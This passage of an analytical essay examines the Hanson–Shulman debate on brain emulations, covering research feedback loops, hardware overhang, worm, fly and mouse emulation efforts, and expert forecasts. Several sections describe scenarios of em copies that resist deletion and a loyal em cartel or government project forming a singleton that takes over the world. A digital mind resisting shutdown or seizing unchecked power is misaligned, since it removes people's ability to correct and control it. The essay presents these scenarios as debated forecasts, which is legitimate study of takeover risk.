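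Research also uses computers for experiments, which Shulman's loop does not account for. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this objection with a formula economists use to combine two inputs, here researchers and computing. Under one setting, in which neither input substitutes well for the other, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold.

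That cap drastically changes the result in the illustration. The human project was adding a thousand researcher-years a year, so the ems could add the equivalent of at most 30,000 a year, however many there were. After a year the stock would have quadrupled. Efficiency would have quadrupled if it grows in proportion to *s*, and doubled if it grows as the square root of *s*. The cap might be looser for ems than for other software, because many of the experiments would consist of running ems, which would take less computing power as ems became more efficient. Comparisons with the gold standard would still take as many resources as before.

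Shulman considered where the hardware would come from. A government could hand over a large part of the country's server farms. He thought a private firm would probably lose its technology to the government under national security laws, but if left alone it could sell music, games and books online without revealing that ems had made them. It could also secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their servers, and prove its claim by producing a complex original text immediately on request (pages 109 to 111). If an em cost 100,000 dollars a year to run, a thousand would cost 100 million a year and a million would cost 100 billion. A firm selling anonymous computer games might manage a thousand, but a million seems to require a state, at least at first.

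### Whether cheap ems make cheap research

Hanson called Shulman's argument a "basic economic confusion" (page 112). Selling a product for more than it costs makes a firm rich, he wrote, but being rich doesn't make it better at finding new ways to get richer, and anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky replied that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is the value of what someone gives up by using a thing one way instead of another.

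Suppose an em costs 20,000 dollars a year to run and rents for 100,000. Using it for research appears to cost its owner 20,000, but the real cost is the 100,000 in rent the owner gives up, which is the same amount a rival would pay to rent it. The owner gets rich from renting ems out but has no cheaper researchers than anyone else. Hanson added that if buying from oneself at wholesale prices were such an advantage, firms would band together to do it, whereas breaking up a conglomerate usually makes it more efficient (pages 114 to 115).

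This is correct for an em that anyone can rent, but Shulman was writing about a leader who alone knows how to make a cost-effective em and has reasons to remain the only one. Once the leader sells the em, others may copy the design and drive the price down, so the leader could gain a great deal by improving it before selling. Yudkowsky noted that many information companies keep their source code private and sell only services. A leader who did the same with ems could refuse to let them work for rival em builders.

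Hanson's own scenario also weakens his argument here, because he expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept ems. During that time the owner would have few customers, so it would give up little rental income by using its ems for research, and the true cost of a researcher would be close to 20,000 dollars.

James Miller, an economist who also posted in the debate, argued that the leader would have no financial advantage, because a rival with good long-term prospects could raise all the money it wanted. Shulman accepted this as long as lenders could rely on contracts and property rights, but he doubted that they could collect from a borrower that had just gone through an intelligence explosion (page 116). Miller's argument refutes the idea that the leader would win by outspending everyone, but until the rivals had the design, they could spend their money only on human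 engineers.

### Copies as a cartel

Hanson had made an exception for a powerful cartel, and Shulman thought copying would create one. Ordinary cartels tend to break down because their members have different interests and cheat one another. Shulman wrote that a project that scans a few able people who share an ideology can soon have millions of skilled workers who start with exactly the same aims (page 93). They could buy up hardware in several countries, lobby governments and improve their own design, and the project would not need to hire outsiders who might leak.

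In his more alarming version, a government is in charge and scans only people it has chosen for their intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It tests the copies' loyalty exhaustively, sometimes to destruction, and regularly replaces them with saved versions so that their values don't drift. Some copies run military robots and others watch the population. The result is a singleton, meaning a single power with no rival in the world.

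Hanson answered that a firm would choose people to scan for their sanity as ems and their earning power, and that such people are unlikely to be "pathologically loyal" (page 95). He asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions. Twins do show that a shared starting point doesn't guarantee shared aims, but Shulman's cartel relies on restoring ems from earlier copies, which is impossible with twins.

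Shulman underplayed a drawback of restoring ems from saved versions. A restored em loses whatever it has learned since the save, and his research loop needs ems that learn. He proposed that earlier versions would check how learning affected the values of later ones. Whether they could do this reliably is a hard question about minds that the debate did not settle.

The following day Shulman argued that Hanson's own economy already required strict control of ems (pages 130 to 134). He imagined a Google server farm running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. When a new language appears, copies of Bob, who knows it, can do the work more cheaply, so Google will kill the Alices by evicting them from their hardware. Shulman asked whether they would go quietly or look for allies among the many other ems expecting the same fate. If they resist,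 the human owners are likely to lose their property. If owners can make whole populations of ems submit to being killed, a government could also use such control to take over the world.

Hanson replied that ordinary people in poor cultures have accepted terrible things, including slavery and the starvation of the poor, and that most of those cultures were not totalitarian (page 147). To avoid revolts, he suggested, owners could build in devices that track and disable an em's body, release new versions gradually so that the losers would not all rebel at once, or promise obsolete ems a retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. They could also train copies of one person in several skills, so that the copies would not all become obsolete together.

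Most of these measures work by dividing the ems or buying them off. They might prevent a rebellion without giving anyone millions of devoted followers, so Hanson can answer the claim that the two kinds of control are the same. Shulman's government had an advantage, however, because it chose loyal people before scanning them. Shulman asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would create a singleton. Hanson didn't give a number and asked for the detailed model behind the fear. Shulman said he had one, but that explaining it would take several posts (pages 149 to 150).

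Shulman later developed part of his reply in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which examined competitive pressures that would favour groups of related ems whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups could increase the risk that human values would lose out, but might also help the world solve coordination problems. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, also expected ems to form "clans" of copies. By then both men expected copies to stick together to some extent, but they still disagreed about whether the world would have many such groups competing or one in command.

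### A race between governments

In "Billion Dollar Bots" (pages 117 to 119), Miller imagined a first em that made no commercial sense, built for prestige and a place in the history books. A group with $300 million would rent off-peak computing power instead of buying a machine. If it needed only a thousand hours to prove its claim, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. The em might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

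Such an em couldn't earn enough to cover its running costs, but everyone would know that computers were getting cheaper and would expect ems to remake society within their lifetimes. Miller thought governments would then spend trillions on crash programmes. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone slow down and make ems safe, but each would be better off hurrying, whatever the other did.

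Hanson complained that Miller, Shulman and Yudkowsky all assumed people would expect a total war and act accordingly. He saw ems as one more technology that displaces competitors by costing less, unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war (page 105). He said that wars are rare and becoming rarer.

Shulman argued that people usually spare outsiders partly because they can trade with them or tax them, and that this reason disappears if human labour becomes worth less than it costs to keep a human alive (page 100). The rarity of war among countries that profit from each other's workers is therefore weak evidence of what would happen then. Shulman did not think war was inevitable. He wanted treaties with inspections, and thought governments would no more knowingly permit uncontrolled emulation development than let private citizens own nuclear missiles (pages 104 to 105).

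Miller's scenario also makes a slow start less reassuring. If the first em is expensive and famous, rival firms have time to catch up, as Hanson hoped, but governments also have time to take over the technology. Hanson was right that believing in a race helps to cause one, but to rebut Miller he would have needed a reason to think that governments would not believe in one.

### Which obstacle falls last

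How much hardware the leader has on its first day depends largely on which part of emulation is ready last. If the scans and cell models are ready before computers are powerful enough, the first em takes up the largest computer anyone can afford, leaving no room for a second. Everyone can then see costs fall as computers improve, and ems enter the economy gradually, much as Hanson described.

If cell models are the last technology to be ready, computers will have kept improving in the meantime. Existing machines can run thousands or millions of ems as soon as the models work, so ems arrive abruptly. The same holds if scanning is last, except that the builders will at first have a huge number of copies of only a handful of people, which is close to the starting point of Shulman's cartel.

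Estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom give a rough measure of the difference. They calculated that a whole-brain model of the cells' electrical behaviour would need 10^22 operations a second to run at normal speed. They expected a supercomputer that powerful to cost 1 million dollars by 2033, and thought a project with 1 billion dollars could have one about 11 years sooner. If their trend continued for 11 years after 2033, the cost would fall to about 1,000 dollars. A billion-dollar budget would therefore run one em in 2022, a thousand in 2033 and a million in 2044, so the thousand researchers and the million in the illustration above are about a decade of computer progress apart. These dates assume that supercomputers keep improving tenfold every 3.7 years, as they did from 1993 to 2008, and that this level of detail is enough for emulation.

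Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect one obvious bottleneck, because the technologies develop together and support one another (page 20 of their roadmap). If the work went well, they thought the most likely limits were computing power and the money for large scanning facilities (page 83). A limit on computing power favours Hanson's gradual entry. But they also noted that money can expand scanning and computing fairly easily and does less for gaps in neuroscience (page 26). A late rush of investment could therefore remove every obstacle except the gaps in neuroscience, which are what would produce an abrupt start.

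Hanson thought in 2011 that computing would probably be the last of the required technologies to be ready. His 2008 scenario depends on something like this, because its first em is very expensive and becomes cheap in public view. *The Age of Em* usually assumes competitive markets with low regulation, which is also more plausible if no single project starts with a million workers. His later view that ems will take a century or so is harder to reconcile with a gradual start. On the 2008 trend, a million dollars would buy enough computing by 2063 to run even a model that tracks how proteins and their complexes are distributed in each cell. If ems are still decades away at that point, either computers have stopped improving so fast or something else is delaying emulation. In the second case, the hardware will already be affordable when the first em arrives.

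In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) took up this question for AI in general. They were responding to several AI researchers who had argued that cheap computing power beyond the brain's would arrive within a few decades and the software within about two decades after that, so human-level AI would exist before 2060. Sandberg reported that their main evidence that software is the harder part was that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without anything like the same improvement in machine intelligence.

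If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will be close to the largest its builders can afford, and at first it will grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the limit, computers will be far more powerful than necessary by the time anyone finds the missing ideas. This surplus, which they called a hardware overhang, would immediately allow many copies of the AI or very fast ones. Sandberg concluded that people who expect AI early should expect a smoother start than people who expect it late, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

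Shulman's loop also applies to designed AI. Its three quantities refer to research, hardware and the number of researchers the hardware can run, and the equation is the same whether those researchers began as brain scans or as code. The loop needs only an AI that can do research on its own design, and Yudkowsky had a similar loop in mind for an AI that rewrites itself. If he was right that an ordinary desktop computer of 2008 could run a human-level mind, the overhang for designed AI was already enormous then.

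Sandberg thought people might influence how abruptly emulations arrived. He suggested working harder on scanning and the neuroscience that emulation needs, so that both would be ready before the computers were. He admitted that neuroscience might get stuck anyway, and wrote that the "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too".

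## What laboratories have emulated so far: worm, fly and mouse

Sandberg's warning about a hardware overhang is serious only if brain science lags behind computers, and neuroscientists have published enough since 2008 for outsiders to check whether it does. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers have no clear measure of how far they are from success. They also endorsed the principle that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its main uncertainties and experiments that would reduce them.

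According to a passage quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*, a model of neurons and synapses would need only modestly better microscope resolution. Automating the scanning and image processing would be harder, and working out how neurons function from the images would take "a research push".

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) measured progress since then in recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure, and simulating them. Recording was not one of the roadmap's three stages. Sandberg and Bostrom treated estimating each cell's properties as part of interpreting the scan, but Zanichelli and colleagues think modellers need recordings to set those properties and to check the finished model.

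Electrodes could record from a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now record from several thousand. Researchers can also genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This method, calcium imaging, has recorded about a million neurons in mouse cortex, but it is usually too slow to detect individual spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal). Nobody has yet recorded individual spikes from 90 percent of the neurons in any animal.

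On the website for their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all the animal's neurons, an accurate map of their synapses and a range of cell types, and its neurons must operate on the timescale of real spikes. Meeting this standard does not make a model faithful. They also rated existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

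### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Over 15 years, they sliced worms thinly, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced each neuron through the prints with coloured pens. The map combined data from several animals and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where two cells connect electrically. Researchers have since produced about ten more worm connectomes.

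Nobody has emulated the worm, and computing power is not the reason. Schons (2026) estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, models a worm from the ion channels in each cell up to the muscles and body. The simulated worm can crawl, but its builders had measurements for only a few kinds of ion channel and inferred the rest from other species. Zanichelli and colleagues note that signals in the model pass from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the worm cannot react to what it touches or smells.

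BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, does have that feedback. The simulated worm senses a chemical, moves 96 muscles and zigzags towards the source like a real worm. It has 136 detailed neurons, fewer than half of a real worm's. The team checked five of them against electrical recordings from real cells and set the properties of the others by grouping similar neurons. The correlations between neurons in the model were close to those measured by calcium imaging, with a mean squared error of 0.076.

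This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the team adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity looked right. The better evidence is that removing the synapses or gap junctions disrupted both the activity and the crawling, so the wiring helped produce them. But the model reproduces only crawling, while a real worm also sleeps, searches for food and learns which smells to avoid.

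Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks to predict a worm's activity from recordings of 284 worms. The predictions remained accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The group's scaling estimate was that extending them to roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

A shortage of data explains most of these limits. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, and Schons blames the animal's movements. Its head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The lack of a worm emulation shows that a complete map and enough computing power are not sufficient. It doesn't prove that brain emulation is hopeless, as critics often claim, because some larger animals are easier to record.

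### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, covering about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent about 33 working years correcting it. Correction took 19 minutes per neuron, whereas an earlier team that traced 120 neurons by hand in the same kind of images needed about 11 hours for each.

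Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. Each model neuron was very simple. It added up its inputs, gradually lost the charge, and fired when the total passed a threshold. The strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which was the same for the whole brain. The team used software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to determine whether it excited or inhibited its targets. The constant was the only value they fitted, and they set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second drove a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

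The researchers then stimulated or silenced other neurons in the model and did the corresponding experiments on real flies, mostly on feeding and antennal grooming. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. The model also suggested that a particular class of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

The fly model is the best support so far for Hanson's claim that emulation needs little understanding of how a mind works. Much of the feeding circuit's behaviour followed from the wiring map, though nobody programmed feeding into the model or tuned its connections one by one.

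The model is still far from a virtual fly. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. It leaves out gap junctions and most of the chemistry that changes a fly's mood and alertness, and it does not learn. The 91 percent figure mostly concerns which neurons respond and whether a behaviour follows, in two circuits that biologists already knew well. Shiu also co-authored the 2025 report and holds shares in the fly-emulation company Eon Systems, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose, so the report's account of his model is not independent.

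Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the connections from electron microscope images and trained the network to detect motion in film clips by adjusting the unknown properties of each cell type. Many of the model neurons then responded as their real counterparts do, and the results depended strongly on the correct wiring. But the team had to assume what the circuit was for, and emulation as Hanson describes it is not supposed to require that knowledge.

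### The fly that was not uploaded

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes the fly walking around a sandpit looking for banana and stopping to groom itself, beside a cloud of dots captioned "simultaneous brain emulation". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* puts the model at over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and says the body runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, reports that Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

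Eon Systems' technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims. It calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and credits the brain map and the earlier models to other laboratories. Eon added a link between a brain model and a body.

The evidence is weakest for this link, because a simulated fly can walk without a fly's brain. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control a detailed fly body, and it learned to walk, fly and make rapid turns. *The digital sphinx* shows this more directly by connecting a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body through a trainable network. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to train that network to produce the leg movements of walking. A reviewer for the journal eLife wrote that the paper's main purpose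 was to dispel Eon's "grandiose claims".

A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six, and the trained network must have supplied those instructions. A video of a walking fly therefore can't show how much of the walking comes from the fly's connectome. A developer could find out by scrambling the connections, or substituting another animal's, and checking whether the behaviour gets worse. Carboncopies similarly called for agreed criteria of success and standards of validation.

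### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole. The MICrONS consortium, with funding from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, first recorded about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was awake, in sessions totalling almost 20 hours. It then sliced and imaged the same tissue and used software to identify about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected the software's tracing of just over 1,700 axons.

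No complete map of a mouse brain's wiring exists to build a model from. In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Brain Science instead combined data from many experiments to model a column of visual cortex. The model has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, together about a third of a percent of the neurons in a mouse brain. The team simulated its response to moving stripes and compared the neurons' firing rates and preferred directions with electrode recordings from mice. Independent experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. Another study found that the electrical currents in the model didn't match those in mice, and matching them required changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas.

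The Blue Brain Project has taken a similar approach much further in rats. A model it released in 2024 has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders placed connections where simulated branches passed close to each other, then pruned them to match the densities in real tissue. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this yields a brain that is only statistically realistic. That may be good enough for research on how cortex works, but not for Hanson's purpose, because a statistically typical brain would not have any particular person's memories.

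Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted neural activity in mice without using a wiring diagram. They trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, together with the animals' eye positions and running speeds. The network predicted how neurons would respond to new films. After training on eight mice, it could be adapted to others by retraining only its input and output layers. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction, this is a simulation, not an emulation. The neuroscientists got these good results using the methods of designed AI.

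### Computing power is no longer the main obstacle

Researchers have already simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, covering five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. Schons points out that the team extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation tested the computers and revealed almost nothing about minds.

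Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain with simple model neurons would take about 10^19 operations a second, a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a detailed model of the cells' electrical behaviour. Schons calculates that this would need roughly 20,000 of today's chips, or 20 for a mouse brain. Reading and writing the data fast enough is harder than the arithmetic, since chips in the Fudan simulation spent much of their time waiting for messages from other chips.

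If good cell models existed today, the first em would fill a large data centre, which fits Hanson's gradual scenario. But Schons thinks the main difficulty is getting the biological data to set each neuron's properties. Computers will keep improving while researchers collect that data. Cell modelling is therefore more likely than computing to be finished last, contrary to what Hanson said in 2011. That also makes an abrupt start more likely. Computing could still be finished last if faithful emulation needs far more detail than simple neuron models contain.

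### The cost of a map

Mapping is the part of emulation that best fits Hanson's idea of projecting trends. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the 1986 worm map cost $16,500 in 2025 prices, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. By those estimates, the cost per neuron has halved roughly every five years.

Mammal brains are much more expensive to map. Schons estimates that checking one rodent neuron costs about $1,000 in human labour alone, because it has so many long branches that a person may need 40 hours. He calculates that a whole map would cost about a billion dollars if the total price per neuron fell to $10 for a mouse or one cent for a human. If the price fell from $1,000 at the historical rate, it would take 34 years to reach the mouse threshold and 86 to reach the human one. A human map within Hanson's two to six decades would therefore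 require faster progress than the historical trend.

They have some reason to. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain:

| Item | Wellcome's estimate |
|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years |
| Human checking | $7–21 billion |
| Data | About 500 petabytes |
| Total time | Up to 17 years |

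In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that judges whether two fragments would look like a real neuron if joined. Schons says it reduces human checking about 80-fold, which would cut Wellcome's largest cost item to between $90 million and $260 million.

The other saving is in imaging. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a polymer that swells, so that a light microscope can show details that used to require an electron microscope. One team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex this way in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would take more than 300 years to image a mouse brain, but 65 could do it in five. Researchers can also stain expanded tissue with dyes that identify proteins. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, uses these dyes to give each neuron its own combination of colours, so that software can tell neighbouring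 cells apart.

Schons now believes that a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million. In the same essay he also puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions, which fits the other figures better. Nobody has yet demonstrated these methods on a whole mammalian brain. For a human brain he multiplies the mouse costs by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for later ones.

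Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring specialities count. A few hundred million dollars could speed up the field considerably, so its slow progress since 2008 is a poor guide to what a well-funded effort could do. Investors have not yet shown much interest in a prize that Hanson valued in the trillions, which is some evidence against his picture of them weighing the odds.

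### Why a connectome is not an emulation

A connectome shows which neurons connect and where. To simulate one, a modeller also needs to know how strong each synapse is, how each cell responds to its inputs, and how both change with experience. These depend on molecules that an electron microscope mostly can't show. Shiu's team instead counted synapses and assumed that all of them were equally strong, which was good enough for modelling feeding and grooming but may not be for anything that depends on learning or mood.

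The worm again provides the clearest test of whether wiring predicts how signals travel. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched the others respond. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often took routes the wiring didn't predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no worm simulation yet includes the neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

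Recording a brain's activity is not enough to fill the gaps, because many different sets of cell properties can produce the same activity. Researchers learn more by stimulating some neurons and measuring how others respond. Dean Pospisil and colleagues calculated that the fly's map could reduce the number of measurements needed roughly ten thousandfold, since only about 0.01 percent of neuron pairs have synapses and researchers could skip the rest. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which Randi's results give reason to doubt, at least in worms.

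Microscopes can pick out single living neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. The largest recordings measure a million neurons about twice a second, or 2 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that recording every neuron properly would take 14 billion measurements a second, about 7,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to close this gap in the foreseeable future. They propose to study animals small enough to record completely, learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then apply that rule to scans of larger brains.

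The first good data for this should come from a larval zebrafish. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons, about once a second, and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the finished map in 2026. No one knows whether a rule from fish would hold for mice or people.

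This weakens Hanson's premise that emulation needs only scanners, cell models and computers that existing trends will supply. The builders may not need a theory of how minds work, but they do need a more modest theory that they still lack, of how a neuron's structure determines what it does.

The plan also affects Hanson's argument that copying a brain captures a person's knowledge. Schons expects the first human emulations, which he tentatively puts in the late 2040s or decades later, to combine data from many brains and to lack any individual's memories or personality. Such an emulation would have a human brain's architecture, but an employer would have to educate it before it could work. Capturing a particular person would mean measuring whatever makes that person's brain different. Even in worms of the same age and sex, up to half of the synaptic connections can differ from one animal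 to another, and researchers don't yet know which of those differences affect the worm's behavior.

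## Forecasts and surveys of which route arrives first

Schons attaches error bars of 20 to 50 years to his late-2040s date for a human emulation. The date also assumes that neuroscientists first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, which he thinks could take three to eight years. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to derive such a date more explicitly. He listed what an emulation needs, gave each requirement a range of values, and had a computer draw from those ranges 100,000 times.

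### Sandberg's model

In Sandberg's model the first emulation arrives when the last of three things is ready: computers, scanning or neuroscience. Each run draws these values:

- The level of detail an emulation needs. The draws centre on a detailed model of the cells' electrical behaviour, in line with the 2007 workshop.
- The project's budget for computing, from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely.
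- A curve for the future price of computing, which Sandberg fitted to historical data and which eventually levels off.
- A year in the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins, and the time it then takes to succeed, about 10 years give or take 10.
- The time neuroscientists need to turn scans into a running model, counted from the same starting year, with a much wider spread of 30 years.

Computers count as ready in the first year when the budget covers enough computing power to run one emulation at normal speed. Sandberg then repeated the calculation with older price data, and again with a curve that never levels off.

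| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Middle half of runs | Last obstacle | Runs where computers never suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | 20% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually hardware | None |

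The dates count only the runs that succeed. Runs in which a brain takes the most computing to emulate tend to fail and are left out, which probably explains part of the odd result in the second row, where emulation comes sooner despite worse computing prospects.

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson had objected that an earlier version of the model forced the price of computing down to a permanent floor, which it approached by about 2040. The third row uses a single exponential, which has no floor but puts the median half a century later. That curve follows the long-run trend in prices but misses the faster progress after 2000. The choice of price curve matters more than anything else in the table.

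In Sandberg's model, runs in which scanning or neuroscience finishes last tend to give earlier dates than runs in which hardware does. Sandberg acknowledges that this is partly an artefact of his assumption that the research would start within 30 years. The laboratory record since then suggests that cell modelling will finish last, but this is better taken as a reason to doubt the model's neuroscience input than as a sign that emulation is closer. Sandberg thought that input was probably impossible to estimate, since nobody knows which past projects resemble the problem until they have learned a good deal about it. He also assumed that the problem has a solution, and he described his ranges as "the author's own guesses".

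The model also estimates how abruptly ems would arrive. If hardware is the last obstacle, a million dollars would buy at most one emulation at the start, and working models of smaller animals would give people plenty of warning. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, the same money might buy hundreds, or billions in the most extreme quarter of cases, though Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take those extreme cases. He added that the breakthrough could come long after most people had stopped paying attention to the field.

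### What experts said in 2011 and 2013

Sandberg's model contains no designed AI, so it can't forecast which route arrives first. The earliest evidence on that question is a survey handed out at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) got 35 forms back, from about 41 percent of the participants, and reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

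Thirty-two people answered a question about how similar the first such system would be to the human brain. Of these, 8 chose "extremely close to biology", defined on the form as whole brain emulation or uploading, 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology", and 12 chose completely artificial, related to a brain as a plane is to a bird. With so few answers, this is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

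The one-quarter figure for emulation looks high now, but the respondents were not typical. They were attending a conference run by the institute that published the emulation roadmap, and most had thought about the subject a good deal. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the group was self-selected and that some visitors had come together and probably shared views. Asked for a milestone that would put human-level intelligence within five years, several respondents named the emulation of a monkey or some other mammal. Only one of the survey's questions has since been settled, which was whether IBM's Watson would beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median estimate of its chances was 64.5 percent, and Watson won.

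Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, to which 170 of the 549 people contacted replied. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose any number of approaches, and 29 percent chose emulation, fewer than chose cognitive science (48 percent), artificial neural networks (40 percent) or large datasets (36 percent).

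Ticking emulation didn't necessarily mean expecting it to arrive first, though people sometimes cite the 29 percent that way. Someone could tick it because a half-finished emulation would teach AI designers something. The share also varied widely between groups. It was 46 percent among 72 people who had attended conferences on general AI in Oxford, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised, and zero among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers. By those figures, about two-thirds of all the ticks for emulation came from the conference group.

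The result of zero out of 29 suggests that support for emulation came mostly from people already in the circles where Hanson and Yudkowsky were read. It doesn't prove that leading AI researchers all dismissed emulation, since if 10 percent of them favoured it, a sample of 29 would still include no supporters about one time in twenty. Neither survey found a link between the approach someone favoured and the date they predicted. The median date for an even chance of machine intelligence was 2050 in the first survey and 2040 in the second.

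### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who enters one, opened the question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* in 2016, the year Hanson's book came out. The background text mentions the book. By October 2025, the 434 forecasters put the chance that emulation would come first at 1 percent. The rules, under the title *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, require a functional, lasting and sane emulated human built by directly simulating the brain's connections. It must arrive before any other digital system that equals people in most or all core cognitive abilities, so a language model that met that standard first would count against emulation.

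If neither kind of system exists by 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous. Hanson's later view is that ems will take a century or so and AI longer. If he is right, the question will most likely resolve as ambiguous, so a forecaster could agree with him entirely and still enter 1 percent. Other questions suggest that few forecasters agree with him. On whether mind uploading will precede AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across the board), 88 forecasters also gave 1 percent. Hanson has a bet with Matthew Barnett that ems will come before AGI built from scratch. On Barnett's Metaculus question about the bet, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance as of October 2024.

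As of October 2025, the 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a median forecast of November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. Metaculus does not plan to settle the question until 2300. None of the forecasters will live to see their scores, so they have little reason to work hard on their answers.

The fullest recent argument about the order is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo. It puts AGI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and human emulation decades away unless AGI comes first, so the two ranges barely overlap. The memo takes its emulation date from Schons, so it does not independently confirm his forecast, and its rough estimates were made with extensive use of the AI model Claude. It also states that everyone who has thought about the question seems to agree on this order,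 but Hanson, who has thought about it for over thirty years, does not.

The memo gives a reason to expect an em later than Schons's date, which is for something weaker. Most models of brains keep the strength of each synapse fixed. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a memory or learn a job. To fix this, researchers need to know how synapses change over hours and days. They can't watch these changes across an intact brain, because the methods that show individual synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. On this reasoning, an em that could replace an office worker would come later than the late 2040s, perhaps much later.

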